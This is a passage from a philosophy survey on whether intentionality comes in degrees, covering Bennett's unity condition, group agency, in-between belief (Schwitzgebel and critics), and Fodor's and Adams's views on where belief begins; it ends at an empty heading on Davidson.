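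Bennett's other example is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We would naturally say the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. But suppose a single mechanism controls the behaviour, and the fly's distance and position determine when and where the tongue goes. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He takes the plausibility of this reaction as evidence for the unity condition. He does not claim that chameleons actually work this way.

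To apply the test, we need a way to tell when a class of inputs has a mechanistic unity. Bennett distinguishes sensory kinds from evidential kinds. Inputs belong to one sensory kind if they are alike in themselves, as when a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. They belong to one evidential kind if all they share is that each is evidence for the same thing, such as that something the animal can do would bring it food. Similarly, outputs may be of one motor kind, such as a flick of the tongue, or may be alike only in tending to produce the same result. If a sensory kind covers all the inputs and a motor kind covers all the outputs, that description is preferable and the belief-desire account loses its justification.

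The animal's senses, not the observer's, determine what counts as a single sensory kind. Human observers might see that an animal responds whenever a companion is frightened, and find nothing else in common among these occasions. But if frightened companions always give off the same smell, and the animal is responding to that smell, its inputs belong to one sensory kind. The test must also allow for mistakes, since an animal sometimes snaps at a piece of bark the size and shape of a fly. Bennett therefore counts a situation as relevant if, given what the animal can perceive, it is significantly similar to situations in which food really is available.

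Bennett says that the line drawn by the unity condition is a matter of degree. The condition rules out intentionality when a single mechanism produces the whole pattern and favors it when thousands of mechanisms do. For many cases in between, he calls intentionality "so-so: permissible but not very good". But he notes elsewhere that a scale can have a bottom end, and that some things can "fall right off" it. He can therefore agree with Dennett about degrees but not about the thermostat, which Dennett puts at the bottom of the scale and Bennett leaves off it. Bennett supports premise 3 only in part, because he thinks a thing that fails the unity condition outright has no beliefs, however well it does in other ways.

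It isn't obvious how to count mechanisms. Bennett treats rules that differ only in the settings of a few parameters as a single mechanism, so a chameleon that aims at flies in different places does not have a separate mechanism for each place. He also allows two mechanisms to share most of their physical parts, so dissecting the animal would not reveal how many it has. It is unclear how many parameters count as "a few". This vagueness matters little if the condition is meant to support graded judgments, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the condition to draw a sharp line.

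### Three objections to the unity condition

Davidson took Bennett to imply that a creature could lose its right to be described as a believer because someone discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replies that Davidson misunderstood him. The creature's status depends on whether there is a single mechanism, whether or not anyone knows about it, so a discovery could show that people had been wrong about the creature but would not change its status.

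The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition makes it spurious to explain a creature's behaviour by beliefs and desires if it has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, there is no strong intuition that it is thinking about flies. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues, it looks like a thinker, but it also meets the condition, because varied inputs are enough. He dismisses as magic the remaining possibility, in which a simple, unvarying stimulus is followed by many different movements that somehow always suit the occasion.

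Bennett answers the first half of Peacocke's case by appealing to intuition, though later in the same paper he says that intuitions about such marginal creatures are not worth much. He can give up the appeal, because his main argument is that belief-desire explanations need a justification and only the unity condition supplies a good one. But a reader who thinks these explanations need no such justification, because they are true of the creature, will consider Peacocke's objection unanswered.

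The last objection is that people know too little about animal nervous systems ever to rule out a single mechanism with confidence. Bennett thinks they easily could. An animal that gets food by leaping, swimming, biting and keeping quiet uses many different muscles, and some of the same muscles in different ways. When the clues also come through several senses, it is not credible that one mechanism explains all this behaviour.

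### How the conditions come apart

Bennett himself insists that satisfying the unity condition is not enough for having beliefs and desires. He imagines Joe, who hates about forty cities. These happen to be all and only the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, but he has a different reason for hating each one. The generalization about ward systems is true, yet it gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he encounters. Similarly, an animal could by coincidence contain many mechanisms that each help it get food. Its behaviour would fit the pattern of wanting food, but that pattern would not help anyone predict how it would respond to a new clue.

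Natural selection and the ability to learn, which Bennett calls educability, could each make the pattern more than a coincidence. Natural selection tends to preserve mechanisms because they get food, so an observer who has seen some of these mechanisms can expect others. An animal that wants food and learns from experience will probably find ways of getting it that nobody has yet seen it use.

Bennett argues that either condition could hold without the other. Evolution might produce animals with a huge range of finely adjusted instincts and no capacity to learn. They would seem intelligent until their surroundings changed, but they would keep using a way of getting food even after it began to lead to something unpleasant. Conversely, an animal might inherit its parents' ability to learn but acquire, through a freak set of mutations, a goal they never had and many mechanisms for pursuing it.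 Bennett would bet that no animals of the first sort exist, and he calls the second story utterly improbable. Premise 2 requires only that the conditions can hold separately, so imaginary animals are enough to support it. But if the conditions rarely hold separately in real animals, the profile of a real animal will contain fewer surprises than one would expect from the argument.

Machines offer less fanciful examples. The philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime or two nickels. The first nickel has no immediate effect but changes how the machine responds later, and Bennett notes that this copies one feature of real thinking. But he denies that the machine even crudely wants a nickel, because it does nothing that it "thinks" will get it one; the thermostat at least has something like a goal.

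Beliefs about beliefs are a further condition, and Bennett tests for them similarly. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want the others to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. Bennett looks for the simplest description that fits all the situations in which the monkey calls, and no others. If it sometimes calls when the others are already in the trees, "this will make them climb" doesn't fit, but "this will make them be in a tree, whether by climbing or by staying put" does, without referring to beliefs. A stronger case for beliefs about beliefs would need calls in situations whose only common feature is that a call would get the others to act in whatever way suits the news that there is a leopard nearby. Bennett thought it unlikely that anyone would ever have enough evidence to say that a nonhuman animal had tried to make another believe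 something. An animal could therefore meet his original condition to a high degree and have no beliefs about beliefs.

### Groups as intentional subjects

People routinely say what companies, trade unions, churches and governments believe and want, though these groups have no brains of their own. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out three conditions that Christian List and Philip Pettit use to decide whether such talk can be literally true. An agent must have states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that motivate it (such as desires or preferences), and the ability to process both and act on them. List and Pettit take these conditions to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency, and they argue that groups can meet them.

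Meeting these conditions takes more than having a goal. Pettit illustrates this with a robot that has to reach its goals in different settings. The robot must register what is particular about each setting and change in response, and this changed state must keep shaping its behaviour as it acts. A group can do something similar by collecting reports, recording its conclusions and telling its staff to act on them. But a group forms its beliefs from what its members think, and this can go wrong even if every member is perfectly rational.

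Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are deciding whether to offer someone a university job. They want to appoint the applicant if and only if the applicant teaches well (P) and does good research (Q).

| | P: teaches well | Q: does good research | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ben | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Cara | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts, 2 to 1 | accepts, 2 to 1 | rejects, 2 to 1 |

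If the committee accepts whatever most of its members accept, it is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. It holds that the applicant teaches well and that the applicant does good research, but denies that the applicant does both. Someone trying to predict the committee from its beliefs and desires couldn't tell whether it will make the offer, because its first two views imply that it will and its third implies that it won't.

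To become interpretable, the committee has to stop adopting the majority view on every question. It could vote only on P and on Q and then draw the conclusion, but it would then appoint the applicant even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. It could vote only on "P and Q" and take no view on P or Q separately. That would keep it consistent, but an interpreter would have less evidence to work with, and the committee could not tell the applicant what was wrong. Or it could vote on all three propositions and reconsider one whenever the results conflict. Any of these rules would make the committee more coherent on this question without changing its aim or its members' access to the evidence. This supports premise 2 with a real example, since a committee could quickly adopt such a rule.

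Some philosophers object that only the members are really agents. Suppose the committee votes on P and Q separately. Ben accepts P, but he sees that the vote will lead to an appointment he opposes, so he votes against P as well. P now fails by two votes to one, and the committee turns the applicant down. Its official view is that the applicant teaches badly, although two of the three members privately think otherwise. An observer who knows about Ben's tactics can explain this result, but one who treats the committee as a single mind weighing the evidence cannot. On this objection, groups are at best useful fictions, and what they do is always explained by what individuals want and how they deal with one another.

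A defender of group agents can reply as Bennett replies to the chemist: a lower-level explanation of each episode does not show that the higher-level pattern is missing. A university may keep the same policy for decades while its members come and go and vote for quite different reasons. Someone who knew only the members would have no simple way to describe what stayed the same. This reply is convincing for groups whose decisions are consistent over time. It is weaker for a committee whose members constantly vote tactically, because its official beliefs then stop tracking the evidence. According to the argument for degrees, tactical voting makes the committee meet one condition less fully but does not settle whether it is an agent.

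### From yeast to beliefs about beliefs

Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, applies the idea of degrees of intentionality even to single cells. He is replying to Adams, who complains that biologists stretch the word "cognition" by applying it to bacteria and plants. Sims agrees that cognition requires intentionality, but he thinks intentionality ranges from weak to strong with no sharp cut-off.

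At the weak end, the internal activity that drives an organism's adaptive behaviour is about something. Sims's main example is yeast. Some wild strains prefer to feed on glucose. When the glucose around them starts to fall, they begin preparing to digest another sugar, galactose, before the glucose has run out, even though this uses up resources. Sims says that the activity in the cell both describes what is coming (there will soon be no glucose) and directs a response (start preparing for galactose now). It can also be wrong, for instance if a small dip sets off the preparations where glucose is generally plentiful.

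For Sims, a response to the surroundings counts only if the organism uses resources now for the sake of greater stability later. A simple reflex that restores some normal level does not do this. Living things that only react would not have even the weak sort of intentionality, and Sims leaves it to biologists to find out how many of them there are.

Beliefs and desires made up of concepts are at the strong end. Someone can believe that black widow spiders are poisonous where there are none, and may never have reason to act on the belief. In weak cases, the internal state always leads to action. When the bacterium *E. coli* is heading towards more glucose, it immediately tumbles less often and so keeps going in roughly the same direction. Sims describes how, between these extremes, internal states come to depend less on what is happening at the moment, influence behaviour over longer periods,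 and can affect it without leading to any particular action. For example, a person locked out of a flat can think through a way back in without trying it. Eventually a subject can have beliefs about its own beliefs, such as the belief that one of them is false.

Sims suggests that strong intentionality evolved from weak intentionality because it helped organisms cope with more complex surroundings, especially those in which the same cue could mean different things. He also points out that many cognitive scientists study abilities that don't seem to require concepts. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land. This is a good reply to Adams's claim about what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition", but it does less to show that the yeast and the person have different amounts of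 the same thing. Gradual evolution doesn't show this either, since wings may have evolved gradually from limbs that were no use for flying.

The yeast would also do badly on the unity condition. As described, its behaviour seems to fall under one mechanistic generalization, that a drop in glucose switches on the preparations for galactose. Sims would say that the response is more flexible than a reflex because the cell combines information over time. But Bennett requires that nothing simpler than their value as evidence could unite the inputs, and a falling level of one sugar is about as simple as inputs get. Sims's scale therefore starts lower than Bennett's, and someone could accept that intentionality comes in degrees while denying that single cells have any.

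### Five conditions compared

The conditions in the table below come from several authors. Varied means to one goal comes from Bennett's unity condition. Sensitivity to evidence draws on his evidential kinds and on Pettit's robot. Sensitivity to changes in what is wanted means that behaviour changes when the goals do, even if the surroundings stay the same. It develops List and Pettit's requirement that an agent have motivating states. Coherence is the condition that the appointments committee failed to meet. Beliefs about beliefs appear in Bennett's discussion of monkeys and at the strong end of the continuum that Sims describes. The chameleon in the table is the imaginary one with a single mechanism. The entries are rough judgements.

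| | Varied means to one goal | Sensitivity to evidence | Sensitivity to changes in what is wanted | Coherence | Beliefs about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None: one switch | Very little: one temperature reading | None of its own: someone has to turn the dial | Hardly applies: too few states to conflict | None |
| Chameleon | None: one kind of tongue strike | Little: the fly's distance and position | Some, if hunger turns the response on and off | Hardly applies | None |
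| Hunting mammal | High: stalks, chases, digs, waits | High: sight, smell and sound | High: hunts when hungry, flees when threatened | Fairly high in everyday matters | Doubtful |
| Committee | High: can write letters, hire staff, change its rules | Varies: depends on honest reports and votes | High, if it acts on its new decisions | Low or high, depending on its voting rule | Yes: it can form a view of what applicants believe |
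| Adult human | High | High, with lapses | High | Fairly high, never perfect | Yes |

The adult human does at least as well as the thermostat in every column that applies to both, so ranking them as intentional subjects does not require weighing the conditions against each other. The mammal and a badly organised committee are harder to compare, because the mammal does better on coherence and the committee on beliefs about beliefs. Premise 3 gives no reason to weight either condition more heavily, so the argument for degrees does not by itself put everything on a single scale. Ranking the mammal and the committee would require combining the conditions into one score and justifying the weights.

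## The view that a person can be between believing and not believing

An animal or a committee can meet some of the conditions for being an intentional subject without meeting the others. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that a single belief can be incomplete in a similar way. In his cases of in-between belief, a person thinks, feels and acts partly like someone who believes a thing and partly like someone who doesn't.

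He compares believing something with having a personality trait. A hot-tempered person flares up at minor provocations, cools off slowly and is quick to feel frustrated, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this pattern. He calls the pattern a dispositional stereotype, meaning the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with the trait, and he thinks beliefs have stereotypes too. The one for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes three kinds of disposition:

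- Behavioural: going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or telling a thirsty guest that there is some.
- Cognitive: concluding that there is beer in the house.
- Felt, or "phenomenal": being surprised to open the fridge and find none.

A person believes something if they match the stereotype of believing it closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition in the stereotype is necessary or sufficient, but some are more central than others. How close the match has to be depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a girl learns for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Without disagreeing about her state of mind, someone predicting her mark in a quiz on dates can say that she believes it, while someone interested in her grasp of history might not.

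Some failures to match the usual pattern for a belief don't count against having it. Joe, who is stingy, can tell his guest that he has no beer and still fully believe that there is beer in his fridge, because his stinginess excuses the mismatch. Schwitzgebel admits that no rule separates excused failures from real ones. He looks at whether the failure is confined to a narrow range of situations or comes with many others. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that it will hold him, since little else about him suggests otherwise.

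### Ben and Juliet

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes two people whose failures are harder to excuse. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next day he drives towards it anyway, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and does the same the day after. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but many of her reactions to black people don't fit that view. The table sorts the details by kind of disposition. The entries on Ben's feelings are guesses at what his case implies.

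| | Fits the stereotype | Departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, behaviour | Might take the right turning if the car in front did | Heads for the closed bridge two days running |
| Ben, inference | Realises at once that he needs another route | Allows no extra time, and overlooks that the new route passes the dry cleaner's |
| Ben, feeling | Annoyed with himself, not puzzled, when he sees the bridge | No unease on the way there |
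| Juliet, behaviour | Defends racial equality in argument | Grades black students less fairly |
| Juliet, inference | Finds the evidence for equality compelling | Needs more evidence to conclude that a black job applicant is clever |
| Juliet, feeling | Shocked by openly racist remarks | Surprised when a black student says something insightful |

Whether to say that Juliet believes in equality depends on the purpose. Someone wondering which side she will take in a debate can say yes. A black student advising another about her class can fairly say no. But a careful description has to list how she matches the stereotype and how she doesn't, and Schwitzgebel thinks there is no further fact about what she really believes.

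Other philosophers want a definite answer. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman tie belief to reflective judgement, so on their view Juliet believes in equality. Gendler calls her automatic reactions "aliefs" and says that, unlike beliefs, they don't respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. Automatic reactions can adjust to new facts, as when people who start parking in a new place soon walk there without thinking, while Juliet's considered opinion is bound up with her politics and might well survive good evidence against it. David Hunter takes the opposite view to Gendler and Zimmerman and holds that people can believe things they judge to be false. Juliet would then believe that black people are less intelligent, however sincerely she denies it. If forced to choose, Schwitzgebel would lean towards Hunter's answer, because her students and colleagues have to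 deal with her conduct. But he objects that it ignores how she reasons when she stops to think.

His case for a middle answer is partly practical. He argues that if sincere judgement were enough for belief, people could too easily think themselves free of prejudice. That is a good reason to use the word "belief" his way, but someone could accept it and still think there is a hidden fact to find about what Juliet believes.

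Ben's case raises a problem for this view. His wife might naturally say, "You know the bridge is closed", and most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. Schwitzgebel accepts that Ben knows the bridge is closed, and rejects the principle that knowledge requires belief. He takes knowledge to be a capacity, which Ben has throughout, and belief to be a tendency, which Ben has only in part.

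### Whether confidence can explain these cases

Schwitzgebel argues that a case like Juliet's differs from simply being unsure, and gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticizes a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. When her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his denials. In some situations she is quite confident that he smokes marijuana, and in others she is quite confident that he doesn't, whereas someone who is unsure about an election might have a steady credence of 0.6.

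An average credence wouldn't describe Juliet accurately. Suppose her credence in racial equality is 0.95 in a seminar and 0.2 when she looks around a new class. The average is 0.575, but someone with a constant credence of 0.575 would hedge in both places, and Juliet doesn't hedge in either.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that this rules out only a fixed credence. A person can consistently give a claim a credence of 0 relative to one body of background information and 1 relative to another. He suggests that in-between believing might just be having a credence that is highly sensitive to context. He also warns against judging credence by feelings. As Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926, people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted, so Ramsey proposed measuring credence by bets.

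Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He also imagines her marking a black student's essay on racial equality. She agrees with the essay's conclusion but undervalues the essay, so she reacts at the same time like someone who believes in racial equality and like someone who doesn't.

The lawn is the weaker example. Juliet could have the whole set of context-dependent credences while she mows, just as she has all her dispositions. But her attitude would then be a long list of how confident she would be in different circumstances. That is close to the description Schwitzgebel recommends, and it gives up the single number that made credence attractive. The essay is harder for Rowbottom to explain because both reactions occur in the same context. Ben's case is also hard for him to explain, since Ben learns nothing between reading the email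 and setting off that should make him doubt it. But Rowbottom allows that credences may shift for reasons that the usual theory of rational updating leaves out, such as mood.

Rowbottom also objects to stereotypes. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle listed what someone who believes that the ice is thin will tend to do, and Rowbottom counts nine items. A prankster might tell himself that the ice is thin, draw the consequences, skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters, but never tell or warn anyone else, agree with those who say it or contradict those who deny it. He matches only five of the nine items, yet he is certain that the ice is thin and hopes to see someone fall in. Rowbottom grants that excusing conditions deal with the prankster, but he also asks how anyone could measure the proportion of a stereotype that a person matches if the list of dispositions is endless. Schwitzgebel agrees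 that it is and claims only a rough comparison. His view therefore gives no number for how far Juliet believes in equality, and it may not even let us rank two people by how fully they believe something.

### Stored beliefs that people do not always use

Representationalists have a different explanation of why Ben and Juliet seem undecided. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) take believing to be a relation to a mental representation, which the mind stores much as a computer stores data. A stored belief may have no effect on a particular occasion because the process that guides behaviour fails to retrieve it. On this account, Ben definitely believes that the bridge is closed, but his driving doesn't draw on that belief.

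This lets them attribute the degrees to how many parts of the mind a belief is available to and how easy it is to retrieve. Someone who can pick an old acquaintance's name from a list but can't recall it unaided may have the name fully stored, or she may have lost it and be relying on something else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such cases seem to have no answer only because the descriptions leave out the details that would decide them.

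They explain Juliet by supposing that people store beliefs in separate fragments that can conflict. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, which can't all be true. On this view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief that guides her speech and conscious planning and a racist one that guides her quick reactions. Geraldine believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even when she is busy at work and not thinking about him.

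Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest using response times to test whether a belief is stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will also agree that there are fewer than 127. Other things being equal, she should take longer to agree if she has to infer this than if she has it stored. They concede that response times are an imperfect guide, since a stored fact that someone hasn't used for years can be slow to retrieve.

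Schwitzgebel had already argued in 2010 that a person can have a representation without believing it. The early stages of vision, for example, involve many representations that nobody believes. A belief has to be integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, and integration can be partial. So even if Juliet's mind contains both representations, she may not fully believe either. He added that representationalists' talk of putting sentences into a "belief box" makes their theory look more all-or-nothing than it has to be.

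The two sides could therefore agree on what is going on inside Juliet and still disagree about how many beliefs she has. For example, according to Schwitzgebel (2022), *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Mandelbaum holds that anyone told that dogs are made of paper comes to believe it, even after rejecting it as obviously false, because the representation gets stored and begins to influence their thinking. Most people would require more than this to call something a belief. But if a theory requires the representation to have enough influence, its defenders have to specify how much is enough, and there will again be borderline cases.

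### The psychological evidence for stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that experiments on how beliefs change and affect behaviour favour the view that beliefs are representations. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring, pointless task, turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others who were waiting that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but lying for $1 conflicted with people's belief that they were decent, and they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum likewise explain Geraldine's harshness about her friend as relief from the conflict between two stored beliefs.

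In another design, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked almost equally, and then rank everything again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens only in people who don't remember their first ranking, and that the effect is larger in people with amnesia, so they conclude that the process is unconscious. But choosing between near-equals may reveal a slight preference that the first ranking missed, so the second ranking could differ even if nobody had changed their mind.

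Two further findings bear more directly on the form of beliefs. People asked to pile up the spades and clubs from a pack are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pile up the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though the piles are identical. In a 2012 experiment, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then responded more quickly to an 8 after being shown a 3 too briefly to notice it, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that beliefs have parts arranged much like the words in a sentence, and that the mind draws inferences by responding to this arrangement.

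A dispositionalist could say that someone who believes she must avoid diamonds and hearts is disposed, among other things, to sort slowly. That describes the result without explaining it, so representationalists have the stronger argument on this point. However, these experiments did not look for two conflicting representations in someone like Juliet. They make it plausible that minds store structured representations, but they do not show that storing a representation is the same as believing it.

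Schwitzgebel accepts that internal structures explain behaviour but sees no need to define belief by them. Nobody thinks that an extravert must have a switch in the head set to "E", although something in the head surely explains why extraverts behave as they do. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he adds that representationalists have to say which representation causes a given action. For example, a woman who gets up to fetch a beer believes "there is beer in the fridge", "there is beer in the fridge door" and "there is probably some beer left", and any of these might be the cause. But in a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he says that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found a single structure shared by everyone with a certain belief.

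### Moore and Botterill's objection

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that most beliefs have no stereotype to match, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates drank with no doubt about what was in his.

Moore and Botterill grant that some beliefs have typical effects, as when people who think it is raining take umbrellas. But when two people believe that it is 6.30 a.m., one may get out of bed and the other go back under the duvet. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any connection with most people's everyday desires. At most, those who hold it will say so if asked, provided they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance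 between two places by how long the journey takes, which depends on how one travels.

Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper already contained part of an answer. Schwitzgebel is not trying to reduce the mind to behaviour, so he can mention desires in the stereotype, as in "goes to the fridge if she wants a beer". His stereotypes also include cognitive and felt dispositions, which give someone with a belief about something remote more ways to match the stereotype. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will presumably conclude that he died on an island, and be surprised by a plaque in Paris saying he died there. Moore and Botterill count such inferences and feelings as effects of the belief, not as what it consists in, so the example won't persuade them. They are right, though, that a full stereotype for "it is 6.30 a.m." would have to cover so many desires and situations that it would not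 resemble the short list for the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

Moore and Botterill also object that "in-between" lumps different things together. They attribute the fading memory of a name to poor access. In Ben's case, they say, either his old belief about the best route still controls what he does or habit takes over when he is tired. They also discuss a version of Juliet who says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to pictures of conventional white beauty. They think she has a conscious belief and a conflicting unconscious state of a different kind. Saying only that someone partly matches a stereotype misses these useful distinctions. But Moore and Botterill don't conclude that there is always a definite answer about what a person believes. They say that representationalism needs no rule for when someone "really believes" a thing, and that this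 can be vague even if the facts about her representations are not. One can therefore reject dispositionalism and still accept that some people are between believing and not believing.

### From an unclear belief to an unclear believer

Even if a person can hold a belief to some degree, it does not follow from this alone that being an intentional subject comes in degrees. A country with a disputed border is still definitely a country. Similarly, Juliet is clearly an intentional subject even if it is unclear whether she holds a particular belief, and so is the child who half believes that Daddy is a doctor.

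To get from in-between belief to degrees of intentionality, we would have to assume that being an intentional subject consists in having enough beliefs and desires, and that something could be an in-between case for all or nearly all of them. If every part of a country's territory were in dispute, it might be unclear whether there was a country. Similarly, something that slightly matched the stereotypes for many beliefs and desires, but matched none of them well, would be an unclear case of an intentional subject. Dennett could accept this account of what an intentional subject is, but anyone who requires some further capacity would not.

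It is also uncertain whether anything is between having and lacking nearly all the beliefs and desires we might attribute to it. Infants are the obvious candidates. Schwitzgebel (1999) argues in *Gradual Belief Change in Children* that children must often pass through states between understanding and not understanding something, such as that objects still exist when nobody can see them. He later suggested that equally good tests may put such understanding at quite different ages, because the relevant dispositions develop unevenly over months or years. But a baby who only half understands that a hidden toy still exists may have a definite desire for milk.

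Schwitzgebel's theory also becomes less useful in the cases that the extra premise depends on. He offers it as an account of when to ascribe beliefs to human beings, and says that stereotypes would have little purpose if people like Geraldine were the norm. Something that matched every stereotype only in part might be a borderline believer, or folk psychology might just describe it badly.

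## Views on which the answer is yes or no

Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has an object and that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it", so he would not have expected to find borderline believers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this claim with shaping much of twentieth-century philosophy of mind. Most later philosophers who agree that there is a line think that minds are physical, so they cannot draw it between the mental and the physical. They look for something that believers have and other physical things lack. Fodor finds it in perception, Adams in concepts, Davidson in language, and John Searle in the source of a state's aboutness.

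### Fodor on paramecia and crumpled shirts

To protect his own theory, Fodor needed a line between things that have intentional states and things that don't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that thinking is computing with mental representations. If a representation of beer explains why a woman walks to the fridge, a critic may ask why a representation of poison doesn't explain why a paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims away from an irritating chemical. The critic can then ask the same question about simpler and simpler things. As *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers 1989) describes the objection, Fodor would end up with no good reason to deny intentional states even to paper clips. Loose talk of computation makes this slide easy. In a review of a book by William Ramsey, Tonneau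 cites Searle's example of the stomach, which passes from state to state as it digests. Mathematics can describe these changes, so someone could claim that the stomach "computes".

Fodor replied in 1986 with *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*. He distinguishes properties that figure in laws of nature, which he calls nomic, from properties that don't. Brightness is nomic, and so is the concentration of a chemical. Being a crumpled shirt is not. There are laws about how cotton creases and how it reflects light, but none about crumpled shirts as such. A sensor can respond to a nomic property simply because a law links that property to the sensor's state. Nothing can respond to crumpled shirts in that way, so a creature that does respond to them must manage it differently:

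1. Its senses register properties that laws do connect to them, such as shapes and colours.
2. It infers from these that there is a crumpled shirt in front of it.
3. To make the inference, it needs internal states that stand for the shapes and colours and for the shirt.
4. So it has mental representations.

The woman and the paramecium fall on opposite sides of this line. The woman can recognise a crumpled shirt whether it is white or striped, spread over a chair or half hidden under a towel, and she can find one in the dark by touch. A law connecting the chemical to the beating of the tiny hairs the paramecium swims with is enough to explain its retreat, so there is no need to suppose that it represents anything.

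The second step assumes that recognising things requires inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) defended a view of this kind against the psychologist James Gibson, who described perception as the "direct pickup" of "invariant properties". If the woman could pick up the property of being a crumpled shirt as directly as a thermometer registers heat, she could respond to shirts without representing them, and Fodor's criterion would fail. Fodor can answer that saying she "picks up" the property only names her ability without explaining how it works.

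Fodor has more trouble saying how anyone could apply the criterion. Male sticklebacks attack rival males, but they seem to respond to the colour red, which is a nomic property, rather than to being a rival, which does not figure in the laws of optics. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that they also attack crude models that look little like fish, provided the underside is red. So to tell which property an animal responds to, an observer must already know something about the internal process that she was applying the criterion to learn about. A sceptic could even describe the woman as responding to nomic properties, since on each occasion some pattern of light reaches her eyes and laws govern its effects there. Silvers concludes that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments inconclusive.

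Bennett can answer the sceptic that what reaches the woman's eyes and hands on these occasions has nothing in common except that it is evidence of a shirt, so her inputs belong to one evidential kind but to no single sensory kind. But his distinction comes in degrees. A fish might recognise rivals by colour in clear water, by smell in muddy water, and by movement when they are far off, and three laws might cover everything it does about rivals. Bennett can call its intentionality so-so, but Fodor has to say whether the fish infers that a rival is near or merely has three reflexes. Fodor's best answer is that this depends on whether the three cues all feed into one internal state that stands for a rival or each triggers an attack by its own route. That difference is real, but there are cases in between, such as a fish in which colour and smell feed into one state and movement does not.

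Lockery and Stich (1989) argue that theorists often make an earlier mistake by assuming that mental representation is a single phenomenon with conscious human thought as its model. If there are several kinds of representation, Fodor's criterion might accurately pick out one of them, and we might still not know which creatures have beliefs.

### Adams on thoughts made of concepts

Even a fish whose cues all fed into one state would not satisfy Adams, who requires states made of concepts. His example, as Sims reports it, is a person in a room that is getting warmer. The temperature of air measures the average energy of its molecules' motion, so when she feels the temperature rise, she also senses that energy rising, whether or not she is aware of it. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Because thinking is selective in a way that sensing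 isn't, Adams concludes that thoughts have a different format from sensory states, and that only states in the format of thoughts have meanings and can be true or false.

Sims compares this to a distinction drawn by the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke means fire, but smoke without a fire is not false in the way the sentence "water is black" is. For Adams, the internal states of bacteria and plants are like smoke. They carry information that helps the organism adjust to its surroundings, but they are neither true nor false. He accepts biologists speaking of bacterial cognition as a convenience, and objects only if they mean it literally.

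Adams rests much of his case on what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition", and Sims says Adams misdescribes their work. Besides studies of how fielders catch balls, Sims cites research on blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see, and on the two streams of visual processing, one of which guides movement. None of the abilities studied seems to depend on concepts. Sims may well be right about how cognitive scientists use the word. But Adams could retreat to the narrower claim that beliefs and desires need concepts even if other kinds of cognition don't.

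The child who says "Daddy is a doctor" is a harder case for the narrower claim. If having a concept means understanding it, she acquires the concept of a doctor little by little, and Adams's requirement does not give a sharp line. Adams could say instead that she has a complete mental symbol for doctors but doesn't know much about them. The format of her thought would then be all or nothing, even though her understanding comes in degrees. But this would allow a creature to have the concept of a doctor while knowing almost nothing about doctors, which Davidson thinks is impossible.

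### Davidson on the dog and the oak tree

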